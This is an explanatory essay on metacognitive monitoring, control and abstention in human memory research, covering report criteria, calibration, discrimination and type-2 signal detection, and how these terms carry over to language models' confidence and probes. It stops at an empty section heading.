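# Monitoring and control in human metacognition, and why language models answer when they are uncertain

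## What monitoring, control and abstention mean

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition. It includes judging whether one has absorbed a page, sensing that a forgotten name is about to come back, doubting an answer just after giving it, and acting on any of these. Psychologists divide it into two functions, monitoring and control. Monitoring is assessing what one knows, or how likely an answer is to be correct. Control is using that assessment to decide whether to answer, withhold an answer, search longer or ask for help. Abstention, one possible result of control, means declining to give an answer, whether by saying "I don't know", choosing an opt-out or passing the question on.

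Suppose a quiz asks what year two countries signed a minor nineteenth-century treaty. A contestant thinks of 1868, feels that 1871 is just as likely, and says "1868". A language model given the same question spreads the probability over half a dozen years, with 1868 slightly ahead at 22%, and answers "1868" in a fluent sentence. Both gave an answer despite a sign that they did not know it.

Monitoring may not have worked, and control may not have failed, in both cases. If the contestant was playing under rules that don't punish wrong answers, guessing was sensible and nothing failed. It is also unclear whether the 22% counts as monitoring by the model or is only a fact about the model that an engineer can look up. Classifying such cases requires definitions somewhat stricter than the everyday meanings of these words.

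### Two levels and two directions

According to Koriat's *Metacognition and Consciousness*, most researchers have adopted the scheme in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). It splits mental processes into an object level, which does the ordinary work of learning and retrieving, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of what the object level is doing. The scheme defines monitoring and control by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level to the meta-level, which updates its model. In control, it flows down, and the meta-level makes the object level start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Two heads of department who discuss their departments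 also exchange information, but that alone does not make either of them "meta" to the other.

Control alone gives a system no information about what it controls, so a system also needs monitoring to control anything sensibly. Nelson and Narens call the two logically independent, even if they are not always psychologically so. A mechanism can issue commands without feedback, or it can be "spylike", with information about the system but no influence on it. Some researchers suspect that language models are roughly spylike.

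Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, use the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading and memorising belong to the object level, judging whether the material has been learned is monitoring, and deciding whether to reread it or stop is control. They add that control also depends on the student's goals and on beliefs about which strategies work. A student who knows they haven't learned a chapter well may still close the book because the chapter is unlikely to come up. A mismatch between behaviour and assessment therefore isn't enough to show that control has broken down.

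Koriat notes that the same operation can belong to the object level on one occasion and the meta-level on another, and that some operations are hard to assign to either level. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, describes an ongoing dispute between monists and dualists about what counts as metacognition. Monists require an explicit judgment about one's own uncertainty, and so some concept of one's own mind. Dualists also accept feelings of uncertainty that guide behaviour without such a judgment, so they attribute metacognition to infants and some animals. Without settling this dispute, one can still ask whether information about likely error reaches a decision and changes it.

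A separate difficulty is that people's reports about their own knowledge may be wrong. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope being studied by someone who wants to know both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. Even a distorted view of their own knowledge is worth studying, because people may act on it.

### Judgments on the way from study to answer

Before study begins, researchers may ask people to predict which items will be hard to learn. During or after study, they may ask for a judgment of learning. For example, a participant who has just seen the pair "ocean–ladder" rates the chance of later recalling "ladder" when shown "ocean".

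The feeling of knowing is the judgment, made during a test without having the answer in mind, that one knows the answer or would recognise it. In the standard procedure, which Koriat traces to work by Hart in 1965, participants first try to recall answers to general-knowledge questions. When they fail, they estimate whether they could pick out the right answer from several options. They then take that recognition test, and the experimenter compares their estimates with the results.

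A person makes a confidence judgment last, after producing or choosing an answer, by rating how likely that answer is to be correct. It therefore evaluates a past performance, unlike judgments of learning and feelings of knowing, which predict a future one. Similarly, asking a language model whether it would be able to answer a question is closer to asking for a feeling of knowing, while asking how sure it is of an answer it has just given is closer to asking for a confidence judgment.

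These judgments inform different decisions. In Nelson and Narens's account of retrieval, a very quick feeling of knowing determines whether a person starts searching memory, as when a game-show player buzzes before the answer has come to mind. If the search finds nothing, the feeling of knowing and the downside of spending more time determine whether the person keeps searching. If the search finds a candidate answer, the person gives it only if their confidence in it meets a threshold. "I don't know" can therefore mean that nothing came to mind, or that the person thought of an answer but wasn't confident enough to give it.

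A person can also have a strong feeling of knowing about a wrong answer. In their example, someone asked for the capital of Australia retrieves "Sydney". Stated confidence doesn't always match inner confidence, either. A person who has two plausible answers but can give only one may report low confidence in it because the other might be right.

### Measuring the assessment and the decision

A forced-report test requires an answer to every question, while a free-report test lets people withhold answers. *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2008) gives the example of a witness who is asked 25 questions and answers 12, ten of them correctly. Coverage, the share of questions answered, is 48%. Of the answers given, 83% are correct, but only 40% of all the questions were answered correctly. Under forced report, the last two percentages would be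 equal. Forced report also removes the option to withhold, so it cannot show how people act when they doubt an answer.

The remaining measures need a record of confidence too. Suppose a contestant, Ana, answers 20 questions. She is 80% sure of each of ten answers, and eight of those are right. She is 30% sure of each of the other ten, and three of those are right.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Ana is perfectly calibrated because she gets 80% of answers right when she is 80% sure and 30% right when she is 30% sure.

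Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Draw one of Ana's 11 right answers and one of her nine wrong ones at random. The right one carries the higher confidence about 75% of the time, if ties count as half, where 50% would be chance. (The technical name is the area under the type 2 ROC curve. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer it to simple correlations between confidence and correctness, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings distorts those.)

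A person can be perfect at either calibration or discrimination and very poor at the other. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) imagine a person who gives every wrong answer a confidence of 40% and every right answer 41%. This person has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. Someone who rates every answer at 50% and gets half of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

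The report criterion is the level of confidence above which a person gives an answer. With a criterion of 50%, Ana gives the ten answers she is 80% sure of and withholds the rest. Control sensitivity is how closely the decision to answer or withhold follows confidence. Ana's is perfect, but it would be zero if she tossed a coin to decide whether to answer each question.

The table shows what happens to her results when one thing at a time changes.

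| What changes | Coverage | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she answers when confidence is above 50% | 50% | 80% |
| She lowers her criterion to 20% | 100% | 55% |
| Her confidence inflates, from 80% and 30% to 99% and 90% | 100% | 55% |
| She ignores her confidence and answers ten questions at random | 50% | 55% on average |
| She follows her confidence, but it no longer has any relation to being right | 50% | 55% on average |

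Lowering Ana's criterion and inflating her confidence give identical results, although inflation doesn't affect her discrimination. In the two random cases, either her control has failed because she ignores good confidence, or her monitoring has failed because she follows worthless confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that a person whose monitoring has failed in this way may not be aware of it. Counting answers and errors can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to measure confidence separately and then check whether her decisions follow it.

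Comparing discrimination across people, or between people and models, can be misleading because discrimination depends partly on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who performs at chance. That person's correct answers are lucky guesses, so the person has no way to tell them apart from the errors. Poor discrimination on a very hard test may therefore reflect the test's difficulty more than weak monitoring.

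### What a dissociation shows

A dissociation occurs when one of two functions fails or changes while the other does not. For example, a brain injury might leave people's discrimination intact while their decisions to answer stop following their confidence. This single dissociation would show that the two measures don't have to change together, but it would not be enough to establish that separate processes produce them.

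However, a single process could produce the same pattern if control demands more of it than monitoring does. Suppose both draw on one mental resource, and good monitoring takes 30 units of it while good control takes 80. An injury that cuts the supply to 50 units then impairs control but spares monitoring.

A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which monitoring fails but control does not, in other people or in another condition. In the example, no level of the resource could produce this result, because any level too low for monitoring is also too low for control. A double dissociation therefore rules out the single-resource explanation, provided that more of the resource never makes performance worse. It supports the view that the two functions are at least partly separable, but it does not show that they have nothing in common or that each has its own place in the brain or in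 a network.

Studies must separate monitoring from control carefully because control depends on monitoring, so poor decisions about when to answer may result from poor assessments. To show a failure of control, a study must find that control sensitivity drops while discrimination holds steady. Evidence that monitoring has failed and control is spared would have to show that decisions still follow confidence even though confidence is no longer related to the truth. People who answer more freely because errors are no longer penalized have shifted their criterion. Their decisions have changed and their assessments may not have, which is a kind of dissociation, but neither monitoring nor control has failed.

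Every dissociation also includes a claim that something did *not* change, and a small sample or a crude rating scale can produce that result even when there was a real change.

### The same terms for a language model

A language model is a large network of numerical operations trained on text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Output-probability confidence is the probability of a whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If "186" has a probability of 0.5 and "8" has a probability of 0.44 after it, then "1868" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22. This is an imperfect stand-in for confidence in a fact, since a model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

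The cycle itself contains no report criterion. If the rule is to always pick the most probable token, the model gives its leading answer whether that answer has a probability of 22% or 99%. Under the same rule, it says "I don't know" only if the opening words of that phrase are more probable than the opening words of an answer. Training may or may not have linked the probability of those words to how likely the answer is to be wrong. Developers can also put the criterion in a separate program that blocks any answer with a probability below 50%. The combined system then abstains, but this isn't evidence of control within the model.

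Verbal confidence is the reply a model gives, in words or as a number, when a user asks how sure it is. The model generates this reply by predicting the next word, as it does with all its text. It can state 90% confidence in an answer whose output probability is 22%.

The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output probabilities. Researchers can record these activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is wrong. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain an internal signal, meaning information about likely error, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers can also alter the activations during the computation and see whether the output changes.

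A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Suppose that at some stage the network holds only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and everything afterwards depends on *a* alone. If *b* is high exactly when the answer is wrong, a probe can identify every error from *b*, even though changing *b* would not affect the output. The probe also relies on researchers having labelled which answers were wrong during its training. Similarly, a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure with a cuff even if the patient doesn't feel it or act on it.

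A readable signal is therefore less than monitoring as Nelson and Narens define it, which requires the information to reach some part of the system itself. Their spy at least knows what is going on. To say the same of a model, we would want the signal to affect some other part of its behaviour. If the model's stated confidence changed with the signal while it kept answering anyway, there would be some basis for comparing it to the doubtful contestant. If only the probe can find the signal, there is no basis yet for that comparison.

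## Formal models of the decision to answer or withhold

A sign that an answer is likely wrong affects what a person says only if the person uses it to decide whether to answer. Much of the research on this decision builds on a model that Koriat and Goldsmith proposed in 1996. The model has few parts, but it predicts how many questions a person will answer and how many of those answers will be right. It also helps researchers identify which part is at fault when someone answers too often.

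### From a candidate to an answer

When a person is asked a question, memory produces one or more candidate answers. In monitoring, the person estimates the probability that the best candidate is correct. In control, the person compares that probability with the report criterion, which they have already set by weighing the benefit of a right answer against the penalty for a wrong one. They answer if the probability reaches the criterion and withhold otherwise. The same rule applies when nothing plausible comes to mind, because the best candidate is then a wild guess with an assessed probability of zero.

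Koriat and Goldsmith deliberately left retrieval unspecified, so their model applies equally to recalling an answer and to picking one from a list. They assume that people cannot directly tell whether an answer is right and can use only their confidence to decide whether to give it. People will therefore tend to follow their confidence even when it does not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

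The model tracks the two scores from the example of the witness with 25 questions: accuracy, the share of given answers that are right (83% there), and quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly (40%). A wrong answer lowers accuracy but doesn't affect quantity, while withholding a right answer lowers quantity. Withholding improves accuracy only by removing wrong answers, and it usually removes some right ones too.

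### The best criterion

Let a correct answer earn *G* points, a wrong answer cost *L* points, and withholding earn *a* points. Let *p* be the probability that the best candidate is right. Answering earns *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Someone who wants the highest average score should answer when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *a*

Adding *L* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *a* + *L*, and therefore

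*p* > (*a* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

When withholding earns nothing, a person who wants to maximize expected earnings should answer only if the probability of being right exceeds the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the sum of that penalty and the reward for a right answer. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, a right answer earned one shekel, withholding earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost either one shekel or ten. The best criterion is therefore 1/2 in the first condition and 10/11 in the second, which matches the .50 and .91 that Koriat and Goldsmith use as their standard.

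Some exams have a much milder penalty. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*, describe a test with five options per question on which each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. One student answers all 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Another answers only 75 and gets them all right. Both score 75. The best criterion on this test is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is also the chance of picking the right option at random. On average, a student therefore loses nothing by guessing, and gains if they can rule out even one wrong option first.

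If wrong answers cost nothing and withholding earns nothing, the criterion is zero and there is no reason ever to withhold.

The value of *a* may also differ from what the rules state. Suppose right answers earn 1 point, wrong ones lose 3 and withholding earns 0, so that the best criterion is 75%. Someone who finds it humiliating to say "I don't know" might feel that withholding is as bad as losing 2.5 points, which lowers their criterion to (−2.5 + 3)/4, or 12.5%. Their guesses will look reckless to an experimenter who counts only points, but they are sensible given how much the person dislikes withholding.

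### Ten questions under one penalty

Suppose Ben takes a ten-question quiz with those official payoffs: +1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding. His best answers to the ten questions have these true chances of being right: 95%, 95%, 90%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. (If an answer has a true chance of 80%, then 80% of a large number of answers like it would be right.) His confidence in each answer equals its true chance.

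An answer with chance *p* of being correct earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, points on average. The two 95% answers are worth 0.8 points each, and the 80% answer is worth 0.2. The 60% answer loses 0.6 even though it is more likely right than wrong, and the 20% answer loses 2.2.

| Ben's policy | Questions answered | Right answers, on average | Share of given answers that are right | Average score |
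|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 10 | 6.5 | 65% | −4 |
| Criterion of 25% | 9 | 6.3 | 70% | −1.8 |
| Criterion of 55% | 6 | 5.1 | 85% | +2.4 |
| Criterion of 75% | 5 | 4.5 | 90% | +3 |
| Criterion of 92% | 2 | 1.9 | 95% | +1.6 |
| Answers five at random | 5 | 3.25 | 65% | −2 |

When Ben switches from answering everything to using the best criterion, he gives up two right answers and avoids three wrong ones, which raises his score because each wrong answer loses three points. Setting the criterion slightly too high or too low makes little difference. Any value between 60% and 80% selects the same five questions, and 55% lowers his score by only 0.6 points. The policy in the last row has the same 50% coverage as the best policy but scores five points less, so coverage alone is a poor measure of how well someone is deciding.

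### Why someone might answer everything

Carla takes the same quiz with the same ten candidates. She answers all of them and scores −4 on average. As with Ana, we can't tell why from her answers alone.

Suppose her confidence is inflated, so that she feels only a quarter of the doubt each answer deserves. She should have 80% doubt about the worst answer but has only 20%, so she is 80% sure of it and surer of the others. All ten pass the 75% criterion, which would be the right one if her confidence were accurate. Her confidence still ranks the answers correctly, so she could get back to +3 by answering only when she is at least about 94% confident.

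Flat confidence is harder to repair. If Carla is 90% sure of every answer, she will give either all ten or none, whatever criterion she uses. Flat confidence doesn't always lead to too many answers, though. If she were 65% sure of each one, their average chance of being right, she would withhold them all and score 0. She couldn't do better without being able to tell the answers apart, because each answer loses 0.4 points on average.

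Alternatively, her confidence may be as accurate as Ben's, but she may have a criterion of 10% and so give the last answer even though she knows it is probably wrong. Or her decisions may have no connection with her confidence. She would agree that a 20% answer isn't worth the risk, but she answers every question anyway.

Collecting a confidence rating for every answer narrows down the cause. Goldsmith and Koriat describe a procedure in which people first answer every question under forced report and rate their confidence, then choose which answers to submit for points. The forced answers show what each person could retrieve. The problem is in Carla's monitoring if all her ratings are 80% or higher, but not if they range from 20% to 95%, like Ben's, and she still submits everything.

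The remaining explanations are that Carla's criterion is low or that her confidence isn't connected to her decision to answer. Her ratings can't distinguish between them, because she withheld no answers to compare with the ones she gave. Raising the penalty for wrong answers may help. If she starts to withhold her least confident answers first, her decisions were following a criterion. If she withholds answers regardless of her confidence in them, they probably weren't. If no penalty makes her withhold anything, we can't tell whether her criterion is stuck at zero or her decisions ignore confidence, because in both cases she would answer every question.

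Most people withhold some answers, which makes control sensitivity easier to measure. Suppose Ben submits the five answers he is most confident in and, on a whim, one he holds with 30% confidence, and withholds the other four. Pairing each submitted answer with each withheld one gives 24 pairs. The submitted answer has the higher confidence in 21 of them and the lower confidence in three. The gamma correlation, the usual measure of control sensitivity, is the difference between those counts divided by their sum, or 18/24 = .75. If Ben had also withheld the 30% answer, gamma would be 1.

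To estimate his criterion, Koriat and Goldsmith would try each confidence level he used and keep the one that correctly predicts the most decisions. Here that level is 80%, which predicts nine out of ten. This estimate is an upper bound on his criterion, because his true criterion of 75% would sort the questions the same way. Researchers have since fitted thresholds to language models' decisions in a similar way.

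### How much withholding can achieve

Koriat and Goldsmith also ran simulations to see what the model implies when the quality of monitoring varies. They first imagined a perfectly calibrated person whose answers were spread evenly over 11 levels of confidence, from 0 to 100%, so half of the answers were right. They then tried each level as the criterion for answering.

As the criterion rose, accuracy increased linearly, while quantity fell slowly at first and then faster. On those assumptions, a criterion of 50% raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers quantity only from 50% to about 41%. Raising the criterion to 100% adds another 25 points of accuracy but reduces quantity to about 9%. Quantity falls faster at higher criteria because the first answers withheld are nearly all wrong, while the last are nearly all right. Letting people withhold answers can therefore improve accuracy with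 little loss of quantity, but demanding near-certainty removes many correct answers.

The simulation then covered two extremes of monitoring. When the simulated person's confidence had no relation to being right, raising the criterion reduced the number of right answers given but left accuracy at 50%. When the person was completely sure of every right answer and had no confidence in any wrong one, any criterion above zero gave 100% accuracy without losing any right answers. The trade-off between accuracy and quantity thus comes from imperfect discrimination between right and wrong answers. Varying the overall share of right answers didn't change the basic pattern.

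The best criterion also depends on monitoring, because the formula works only if confidence is calibrated. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore distinguish a normative criterion, which depends only on the payoffs, from an optimal one, which would earn a particular person the most points given that person's confidence ratings. Someone whose confidence is unreliable should require a higher level of it before answering. For Carla, whose confidence is inflated, the normative criterion is 75% and the optimal one is about 94%. For participants with relatively poor discrimination under the tenfold penalty, Goldsmith and Koriat calculated an average optimal criterion of 100%, compared with a normative criterion of 91%.

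The model leaves out the option of giving a vaguer answer, which people often do. Goldsmith and colleagues use the example of a witness who says that an assailant was "around 6 feet" tall instead of "5 feet 11 inches". The same arithmetic applies to this choice. Suppose that a precise answer has a 50% chance of being right and is worth 1 point, a vague one has a 95% chance and is worth 0.4, and either loses 3 points if wrong. On average, the precise answer loses 1 point and the vague one gains 0.23, so the vague answer is better than either answering precisely or withholding an answer. A test that allows only a precise answer or "I don't know" can't measure this kind of control.

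### Higham's signal-detection alternative

Koriat and Goldsmith took the idea of a criterion from signal detection theory, a general account of decisions based on noisy evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives examples such as deciding whether a medical test indicates disease or whether one has seen a face before. Test readings for sick and healthy people overlap, so a doctor has to choose a cutoff, or criterion. The doctor's error rates depend on both how well the readings separate the two groups and where the cutoff is.

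In the usual memory experiment of this kind, people judge whether a word was on a list they studied. The analysis treats confidence and memory strength as the same quantity. Koriat and Goldsmith objected that this doesn't suit free report, where a witness may remember almost nothing and still know exactly which details to trust.

The psychologist Philip Higham kept their general account but analysed it with type-2 signal detection theory. In a type-1 task, a person makes a decision about the world, and in a type-2 task, the person decides whether that first decision was correct. Submitting a right candidate is a hit, and submitting a wrong one is a false alarm. With a criterion of 75%, Ben submits on average 4.5 of his 6.5 right candidates, a hit rate of 69%, and 0.5 of his 3.5 wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of 14%. With a criterion of 25%, the rates are 97% and 77%. The gap between the two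 rates indicates discrimination, and their overall level indicates how willing he is to answer.

Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, applied signal detection theory to the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admission exam, and set the penalty for each error at either 0.25 or 4 points. In a second experiment he also collected confidence ratings, which he used to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff (an ROC curve).

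Higham argued that this approach reveals things Koriat and Goldsmith's framework does not, particularly the form of the evidence people use. The quarter-point penalty on exams fits a threshold model, in which a student either knows the answer or guesses blindly. The curves showed that this model was inadequate, and the data favoured one in which the evidence for right and wrong candidate answers forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Students who weren't sure of an answer therefore still had graded information about how likely it was to be right, which a report criterion requires.

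His other objection is that Koriat and Goldsmith measure the criterion from people's numerical confidence ratings. If people begin to use the numbers differently, the criterion will seem to move even though their willingness to take risks hasn't changed. Higham made this case in *Accuracy discrimination and type-2 signal detection theory* (2011), and Goldsmith replied in the same book with *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* (2011).

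The disagreement concerned a group in Higham's SAT study who received feedback on whether their answers were right. As Goldsmith recounts it, Higham thought that the feedback only changed how these participants translated their confidence into numbers, and that Koriat and Goldsmith's method would wrongly count this as a change of criterion. Suppose that after feedback a group's average confidence and the lowest confidence at which they answer both fall by ten points, and they answer the same questions as before. They may feel as sure as before but report smaller numbers, or they may have become less sure and lowered their standards to keep answering, and the ratings and answers would be the same either way.

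Goldsmith found the second explanation quite plausible, because feedback that exposes errors should reduce confidence, but he acknowledged that some of the data needed to check it were missing. His method provides a partial check. A change in how people use the scale must move the measured criterion and average confidence together, so if the criterion falls while overconfidence stays the same or grows, that change alone can't explain the fall. If both fall together, choosing between the explanations is a matter of judgment.

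He then argued that Higham's measures carry the opposite risk. If Carla's inflation is milder, so that she feels a third of the doubt she should, her confidence is about 73% in the worst answer and at least 76% in each of the others. With a criterion of 75%, she gives the same nine answers as Ben, whose confidence is accurate, gives with a criterion of 25%. Both have hit rates of 97% and false-alarm rates of 77%. A measure of willingness to answer that uses only these rates will give them the same value, although her problem is overconfidence and his is a low criterion. Koriat and Goldsmith's measure distinguishes the two cases correctly, provided that Carla and Ben use the confidence scale in the same way.

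So each method can go wrong, and it matters which kind of change is more common. Goldsmith said it is hard to think of memory experiments that would change only how people use the scale, whereas many studies of false memory set out to raise confidence in wrong answers. Higham had recommended using the criterion measure only when the experimental change comes after people have rated their confidence. Goldsmith answered that Higham's own measures would then need the same restriction, and that other researchers routinely compare average confidence between groups without it.

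That is a good practical defence, but it assumes that both groups use numbers in roughly the same way. This seems reasonable for two groups of undergraduates. It is much less safe for a group of undergraduates and a language model, whose "90%" may come mainly from how people write percentages in its training text.

A different weakness of the type-2 approach matters more for whether monitoring and control can fail independently. When the approach uses only answers and omissions, it treats the decision to submit as a sign of high confidence. Ben, in the last row of the table, knows every probability exactly but picks five questions at random. He submits half of his right candidates and half of his wrong ones, so this analysis would find that he has no discrimination and would attribute a failure of control to his monitoring. Higham's confidence ratings avoid this mistake, but signal detection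 theory still assumes that people decide by applying a criterion to their evidence. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that this leaves differences in control sensitivity out of the analysis. Leaving them out makes little difference for healthy students, whose choices follow their confidence very closely, but the link can be weaker in old age and some mental illnesses.

The two methods are easy to combine. Goldsmith did not object to measuring discrimination with signal-detection statistics, and researchers can use Higham's curves to test assumptions about confidence that the original model did not address.

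### Where the confidence comes from

Both approaches start from a confidence level and model what the person does with it. Koriat and Goldsmith explicitly leave open what determines that level. *Self-evaluation of decision-making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) contrasts two main kinds of explanation for it.

In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the choice. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and chooses the one favoured by a vague sense of their sizes. The more strongly this evidence favours that city, the more confident the person is. In the simplest version of this account, confidence in a choice between two options never drops below 50%, because evidence that favoured the other city would have led the person to choose it instead.

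People sometimes realise immediately that they have made a mistake, as when a typist feels a wrong keystroke. A second-order account explains this by proposing that people judge a choice using evidence that is correlated with, but not identical to, the evidence that drove it. The judgment also takes the choice itself into account, because the choice is a clue to the evidence behind it.

The second stream lets a person doubt a choice they have already made. Suppose the process behind the choice picks the right city 70% of the time, a separate evaluation favours the right city 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, the choice is right in 56 out of 62 cases, or about 90%. Only the choice is right in 14% of cases and only the evaluation is right in 24%, so when they disagree, the choice has only about a 37%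 chance of being right. If the evaluation merely copied the first process, the two would always agree, and confidence would be 70% every time.

The two accounts make different predictions about when monitoring can fail. In a pure first-order system, confidence and performance depend on the same evidence, so damage to that evidence harms both. In a second-order system, the evaluation can deteriorate while choices remain just as accurate. The evaluation can also use information that the choice did not, such as evidence that arrived just after the choice was made.

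In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau developed meta-*d*′, a measure that helps test whether confidence uses the same evidence as the choice. It expresses how well confidence tracks accuracy in the same units as *d*′, the standard measure of task performance, and is designed not to depend on any general tendency to give high or low ratings. If confidence uses exactly the evidence behind the choice, the two values should be equal. A higher meta-*d*′ suggests that the evaluation had extra information. A lower one is more ambiguous, because a separate evaluation may have been poor or the evidence behind the choice may have become noisier before the rating.

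The confidence given by a language model's output probabilities is first-order in this sense, because the same probabilities select the answer. The model's verbal confidence could be of either kind, depending on whether the stated number is based on those probabilities or on other information about the answer.

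## Experiments on how healthy adults use their sense of knowing

A person who can't recall a name may still feel certain that it is in memory. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether such feelings are reliable. People tried to recall answers, judged whether they would recognise the ones they missed, and then took a recognition test, a procedure that became standard. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling was a fairly good guide to which missed answers they would recognise. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, extended the procedure to two other tests, relearning a missed answer and identifying it from a very brief display.

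In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) reports that studies usually find the feeling of knowing predicts later memory better than chance but far from perfectly. In one of his own experiments, the gamma correlation between the feeling and recognition averaged .55. With a gamma of .55, if a person has a stronger feeling about one of two items and later recognises only one of them, it will be the item with the stronger feeling about 78% of the time.

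Hart explained his results by proposing a memory monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat compares it to a computer's directory, which lists the names of files so a user can check whether one exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from long searches for things they never learned. It would also work independently of retrieval, so a wrong answer that came to mind wouldn't affect its accuracy.

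Koriat also found a flaw in the standard procedure. When asked which small state lies between France and Spain, a participant might say "Andorra", and the experimenter moves on. If the participant says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks for a feeling-of-knowing judgment, which reveals that the answer was wrong. Experimenters who use this procedure also assume that people who answer correctly know they are correct, which is part of what researchers wanted to find out.

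Hart's participants only had to report a feeling. To learn what people do with their sense of knowing, researchers had to give them a decision to make.

### Paying people to choose which answers to give

Koriat and Goldsmith combined forced and free report in their 1996 experiments. In the first, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test, with some recalling the answers and others picking from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question and rate their confidence (forced report). They then took the test again and could skip questions (free report), earning money for each right answer and losing either the same amount or ten times as much for each wrong one.

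| | Recall | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Forced report: share of questions answered correctly | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| Free report, equal penalty: share of given answers that are right | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Free report, equal penalty: share of all questions answered correctly | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Free report, tenfold penalty: share of given answers that are right | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Free report, tenfold penalty: share of all questions answered correctly | 38.5% | 43.6% |

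On the recall test with the equal penalty, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and quantity fell by about nine. People who picked from options gained less accuracy and lost more right answers. Their confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (an average gamma of .68, compared with .87 for recall), partly because a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

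The people who received the tenfold penalty happened to know more answers to begin with. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this and averaged over both kinds of test, the harsher penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. Without the adjustment, the harsher penalty seems not to have lowered quantity in the recall group.

These gains came from withholding answers rather than remembering better, since only 1.1% of answers changed between the two rounds. Withholding can be very effective. In an earlier study, Koriat and Goldsmith paid participants for each right answer but cancelled all their winnings after a single wrong one. A quarter of the participants under this rule made no errors.

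People's decisions followed their confidence very closely. On average, they had been 89% sure of the answers they later gave and 29% sure of those they withheld. Control sensitivity, measured with gamma, averaged .97 for recall and .93 for the five-option test. A single confidence threshold for each person predicted 92% of decisions.

The average threshold was 61% under the equal penalty and 84% under the tenfold one, while the best values for a well-calibrated person are 50% and 91%. People adjusted in the right direction, but not quite far enough. The low threshold under the tenfold penalty may have been more sensible than it seems, because Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay any losses. Someone who suspected they were already in debt could therefore guess without risking any money.

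Confidence correlated more strongly with the decision to answer than with accuracy, which Koriat and Goldsmith took to mean that people trusted their confidence too much. The correlations don't quite show this. Even if confidence predicts accuracy only moderately well, someone making the best possible use of it will give every answer above some confidence threshold and withhold the rest, which also produces a gamma of 1 between confidence and answering. Cases where confidence barely predicts accuracy are more revealing.

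### Misleading questions

In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a 90-question recall test. A third of the questions were ordinary, a third were so hard that people could seldom think of any answer, and a third were misleading, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony". Many people confidently answer Mozart or Beethoven, but it was Schubert. The penalty for a wrong answer again equaled the reward for a right one.

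| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Right answers under forced report | 28% | 12% |
| Discrimination (gamma) | .90 | .26 |
| Control sensitivity (gamma) | .95 | .88 |
| Estimated report criterion | 68% | 63% |
| Share of given answers that are right, free report | 75% | 21% |

The students were about as confident on the misleading questions as on the ordinary ones, and they used much the same criterion for both. As a result, only 21% of the answers they chose to give to misleading questions were right. Under these payoffs, they lost an average of 0.58 shekels per answer on those questions, so they would have done better to leave all 30 blank.

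The misleading questions were also harder, which could explain some of the difference. To test this, Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a set of ordinary but very hard questions, on which people got only 11% right under forced report. Free report raised accuracy on this set to 63%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the 21% accuracy on the misleading questions.

This is close to a failure of monitoring with control spared, but both measures of control fell. Control sensitivity dropped from .95 to .88, which was statistically reliable, and the share of variation in people's decisions that their confidence explained dropped from .81 to .58. Koriat and Goldsmith speculate that confidence in the misleading answers was less stable. Someone might be 70% sure of "Mozart" in one round and 45% sure in the next. If they then withheld the answer, they would be following their current confidence, but the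 decision would look inconsistent with the recorded rating.

Half of the students did the free-report round first, and their criterion averaged 56%. The others, who had already answered and rated everything, used a stricter criterion, averaging 75%. The difference was reliable only for misleading questions. Having to rate their confidence may make people more selective, although having already answered the questions once could have the same effect. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* reports a similar effect in learning, with people who judge how well they have learned items choosing to study more of them again. Experimenters who ask people about their monitoring may therefore also change their control.

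### What the feeling rests on

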